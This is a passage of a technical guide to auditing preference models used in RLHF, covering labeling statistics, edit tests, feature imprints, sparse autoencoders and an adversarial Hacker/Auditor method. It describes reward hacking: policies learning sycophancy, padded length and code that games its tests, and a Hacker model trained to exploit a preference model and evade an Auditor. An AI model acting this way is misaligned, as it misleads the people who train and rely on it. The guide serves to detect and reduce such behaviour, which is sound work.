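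Yet Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Both observations could be true, for instance if many of the rejected links appeared in harmful answers. But a team that knew only about the crowdworkers' preference might have expected the opposite bias.

If a preference model is undocumented, its accuracy on a public dataset is a weak clue to whether it trained on that dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant preference models on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. The model that had trained on those pairs ranked 74% of them correctly, and the one that hadn't trained on them ranked 57% correctly. But high accuracy could also come from training on similar data, and low accuracy doesn't prove that the model never trained on the dataset. *SEAL* reports failures on 49% of the pairs in another dataset that both models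 had trained on.

### Label the reference policy's responses

Next, the team samples prompts of the kind it will use, draws two responses to each from the reference policy, and has people choose the better one without seeing the preference model's scores. Kutalev and Markoff's 56% accuracy came from a test like this. Their breakdown by task is more useful than the average. When the shorter response was better, their preference model was right 62% of the time on text generation but only 37% on translation.

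The number of labels limits how finely a team can divide the results. For an accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is ±4.5 percentage points. If the team divides the 400 pairs equally among eight combinations of task and language, the margin for each is ±13 points. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance and collect about 400 pairs for each. The team can use the same labels to break down results by response length and score range, but the margins will be wider.

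Labelers' mistakes also make differences in the preference model's accuracy look smaller. Suppose labelers pick the better response 80% of the time, the preference model does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. If the preference model's true accuracy fell by 20 points, to 70%, agreement would fall by only 12 points, to 62%. Two such labelers would agree 68% of the time, so having two people label some of the pairs helps a team interpret the results. The team should also have experts check a sample, because ordinary labelers may share the mistakes that the preference model learned.

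### Sample the highest-scored responses separately

A random sample contains few of the responses that optimization will select. A sample of 400 pairs has 800 responses, and on average fewer than one of them would score in the top 0.1% for its prompt. Best-of-1,000 sampling selects a response from that top 0.1% on 63% of prompts.

A preference model's accuracy on pairs of high-scoring responses isn't a good test of whether it overrates them. Accuracy was lower on such pairs in Anthropic's project, but Bai and colleagues point out that good responses may be harder to tell apart and that their scores tend to be similar.

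A better test is to sample 1,000 responses to each of 200 prompts and, for each prompt, have people compare the highest-scored response with one picked at random. This takes 200,000 generated responses but only 200 human judgments. If the preference model predicts that the top responses will win 95% of the time and people choose them 60% of the time, it overrates them by roughly 2.5 in log-odds. The margin of error on the 60% is about 7 percentage points, which is too small for chance to explain the difference.

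This test is also much better at finding rare flaws. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a bad response one time in 10,000, and the preference model scores it above everything else. A team that samples 300 random responses has a 3% chance of seeing it. With best-of-1,000, it would be the top choice on about 19 of the 200 prompts.

Finding no failures in a random sample is generally weak evidence that failures are rare. If 1% of responses were bad, a sample of 300 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, or nearly 10,000 bad responses per million.

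### Make edits that shouldn't change the ranking

A team can test for a suspected bias by editing responses and scoring them again. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user as attributes that preference models can favor over correctness, so these are good ones to test. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a test in which many preference models did little better than chance once the test controlled for style.

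A team can apply the edit to both responses or only one. Wu and colleagues mostly changed both, because even a harmless edit such as adding quotation marks might justify a lower score, but it shouldn't change which response is better. One of their harsher tests added the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. If the ranking changes, the comments outweighed the code in the preference model's scores. These tests need no new human labels as long as the edit doesn't change which response is better, so a team can run them on thousands of pairs.

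Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of Anthropic's pairs in a different tone and kept the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed. The preference model's accuracy was 71% on the rewritten pairs, compared with 74% on the original data. Their robustness score measures which stylistic changes made the preference model switch from the right response to the wrong one. Only changes in how positive a response sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a switch rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second effect to preferred responses, but its notation refers to rejected ones.) These effects are small, since a 13% increase in the odds raises a 10% risk to about 11%.

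People have to think of these edits first, but newer methods automate part of the search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for the scores of 50 response pairs and used edited responses to filter out those that didn't hold, which left six potential exploits. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings improved three preference models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

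The team's own labels can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict labels. In *RewardBench 2*, the search found that apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the labels of safety questions and that Markdown headers helped predict the labels of factual ones. A preference model could do well on such a test by learning the shortcut. In one group of questions, the search tried 95 candidate features and found nothing, but that group could still contain shortcuts that the search can't express.

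### Measure which features the scores reward

Revel and colleagues' "feature imprint" estimates how much each feature adds to a score. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and then fitted

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_{k} \beta_k f_k(x,y) + \text{error}$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's imprint. The term $\alpha_x$ includes everything that depends only on the prompt, along with the constant that comparisons can't determine.

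The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that hadn't been trained on Anthropic's comparisons and 2.09 in the one that had, so the second model scores a harmless response 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first model and 0.81 in the second.

The calculation needs only scores and feature labels, so a team can run it on its own policy's responses without the preference model's training data. A large imprint for eloquence would be a reason to test edits that change only eloquence. A large imprint wouldn't prove a bias, because eloquent answers may also be better in ways not covered by the listed features. Revel and colleagues also found that some feature labels changed when they used a different language model to assign them.

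They also measured "alignment resistance", the share of pairs on which the preference model disagrees with the human label. The model trained on Anthropic's comparisons disagreed with the label on 26% of those same comparisons. These included 8% of all pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. But GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both models got wrong, compared with 86% of those both got right. Some of the 26% may therefore reflect doubtful labels, so a team should have experts recheck disagreements before counting them as errors by the preference model.

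### Look inside the preference model

If the team has the preference model's weights, it can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that no one thought to list. This is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features, chosen from a large set. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The researchers extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

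Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the score. Features for telling the user "you're right" and for "Thank you. No problem!" raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. The edits confirm that the preference model responds to these phrases, but removing the features usually explained only part of the difference in scores. The researchers examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so they could have missed flaws elsewhere.

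A commenter asked whether this works better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and testing the guess with edits. The author replied that the features also help reveal accidental changes made by an edit. No experiment in the post compares the two approaches. Reading and editing takes less work, so it makes sense to try that first.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) automates the reading by having GPT-4o describe each feature from the texts that activate it. These descriptions are hypotheses that the team would still have to test with edits.

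### Train a model to find exploits

The methods so far examine existing responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, the Hacker, to produce new responses that exploit a fixed preference model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the preference model's activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker earns reward for high preference scores and for evading the Auditor, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest responses.

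The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare each one with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. $C$ measures whether, in the preference model's activations, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, so that $G = 2$. Then $S$ is 0.2 if $C$ is 0.9, but 1.8 if $C$ is 0.1, in which case the method treats the response as a likely exploit.

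The trained Auditor can then protect ordinary RLHF. The method multiplies each preference score by the Auditor's probability raised to a power, so suspected exploits earn little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Starting policy | Standard training | KL penalty | Preference model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
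| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy and length with almost no loss of helpfulness. Test gaming fell by two-thirds but was still nearly five times as common as in the starting policy.

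The Auditor's accuracy at detecting exploits is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flags 4–7% of genuine responses and misses 5–9% of exploits, but elsewhere they report an average AUROC of 0.82. Error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least about 0.88 on the same responses, so the two results probably come from test sets of different difficulty.

The researchers also knew which three kinds of exploit to look for. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well (AUROC 0.75–0.77), but transfer to or from test gaming was sometimes close to chance (0.55–0.62). An Auditor may therefore miss a kind of exploit that its Hacker never found. It could also reject a new kind of good answer, because $S$ is high for any high-scoring response that differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction. The researchers acknowledge that the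 method may not catch errors that come from the preference data.

Training the Auditor requires the preference model's activations and a set of genuinely good responses. Beigi and colleagues took these responses from the comparison data and checked them against independent measures of quality. A team without that data would have to use its own labeled pairs, and no one has shown that a few hundred are enough. The team could still train a Hacker without an Auditor, deliberately overoptimizing a policy that it won't release, and have people read the highest-scoring responses.

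### Relabel the policy's responses during training

Checks made before training apply to the reference policy's responses, so the team has to repeat them as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues describe having people compare policy snapshots as a rigorous way to study robustness. In each round, people should compare a snapshot's responses with the reference policy's to see whether quality has improved. They should also compare pairs of responses from the same snapshot to see whether the preference model still ranks them correctly, because further training depends on those rankings.

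Comparing every snapshot directly with the reference policy also avoids a problem with adding up score gaps. If a second snapshot beats the first by 2 points and a third beats the second by 2 points, adding the gaps puts the third 4 points ahead of the first. Bai and colleagues expected people's preferences to show a smaller gap, even if both 2-point gaps were accurate.

Suppose accuracy is 72% on 400 pairs from the reference policy and 65% on 400 pairs from a later snapshot. The standard error of the difference is

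$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{400} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{400}} = 0.033$$

The 7-point fall is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If accuracy hadn't changed, a fall this large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time at any one snapshot. A team that checks ten snapshots has up to a 16% chance of at least one such false alarm.

Missing a real decline is the greater danger. If true accuracy fell from 72% to 65%, samples of 400 pairs would show a drop of at least two standard errors only slightly more than half the time. Detecting that decline 80% of the time would take about 700 pairs per snapshot, and detecting a 3-point decline equally often would take about 3,600. A statistically insignificant result therefore doesn't mean the preference model is still reliable.

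Labelers' judgment can change too, as it may have in Anthropic's project. A team can check whether labelers still make the same choices by mixing some pairs from the first round into every later round.

### Use a second preference model as a cheaper warning

Collecting human labels is slow, so a team may also want an automatic warning. One option is the split described earlier. Bai and colleagues optimized policies against a "train" preference model and also scored the responses with a "test" model trained on the other half of the comparisons. To give both models a common zero point, they first subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set of responses.

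The divergence after about 150,000 training samples suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the train model. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies and test models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the scores agreed early in training and eventually diverged.

Errors that both models share can't appear in this gap. Let $q$ be a response's true quality, $c$ an error that both preference models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their separate errors:

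$$r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{test}} = (q + c + e_1) - (q + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Suppose training raises the train model's average score by 3 points, of which 1 is real improvement, 1.5 is error shared with the test model, and 0.5 is the train model's own error. The test model's score rises by 2.5 points, so the gap is only half a point even though two-thirds of the train model's increase is error. The split is therefore useful when the scores diverge, but continued agreement is weak evidence of quality.

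A team without the comparison data can check the preference model against a second one. It can train the second model on its own labels, although a small dataset may produce a weak model, or use a public model built from a different base model and different comparisons. Public models with different names may not have been trained on different data. Three of the five preference models studied in *One Bias After Another* (2026) share a training pipeline and differ only in their base models, so they could have learned the same mistakes from their data.

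The team can also check whether the policy's scores have left the range where it has human labels, as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness. If the original data are unknown, the team can use the responses it labeled before training, including the highest-scored ones. It subtracts the reference policy's average score for each prompt, then tracks the share of new responses that score above nearly all the labeled ones. A rising share means the team needs new labels, not necessarily that quality has fallen. Scores within the range don't prove safety, because an unfamiliar response can get an ordinary score.

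Kutalev and Markoff also ran standard benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge during training, and treated a drop in any score as a warning. These benchmarks take few resources to run and don't depend on the preference model, but they measure little of what makes a conversation or a summary good.

### Decide what to do with the results

The team should choose its thresholds before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result once training is under way. The thresholds below are untested suggestions based on the calculations above.

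| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Continue | People prefer the new snapshot to the previous one, accuracy is stable within the margin of error, and the highest-scored responses win about as often as predicted |
| Collect labels | The results are too uncertain to tell, or many responses score above the labeled range, or people still prefer the new snapshot but by much less than the preference model predicts |
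| Restrict the prompts | Accuracy is near chance on some tasks or languages but clearly better on the rest |
| Stop and return to an earlier snapshot | People prefer the earlier snapshot by more than the margin of error, or reviewers find a serious failure becoming more common |
| Replace the preference model | Accuracy is near chance on most of the intended prompts, or serious errors remain after retraining on new labels |

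With 400 comparisons between two snapshots, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a win rate below 45% is a clear reason to stop, while 48% is a reason to pause and collect more labels. After restricting the prompts, the team should keep testing the policy on any excluded prompts that users will still send, because training can change its behavior on those prompts too.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimization toward other biases. A team that removes a preference for long answers should therefore repeat its tests of formatting, confidence and flattery, and label the highest-scored responses again.

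The team can check whether a replacement preference model is better by scoring the same labeled pairs with both models. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, and the new model is right on 50 of those and the old one on 30. The new model's accuracy is 5 points higher, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. With separate samples of 400 pairs for each model, the same 5-point difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors. If the team used these pairs to train or choose the replacement, it needs new labeled pairs for this comparison.
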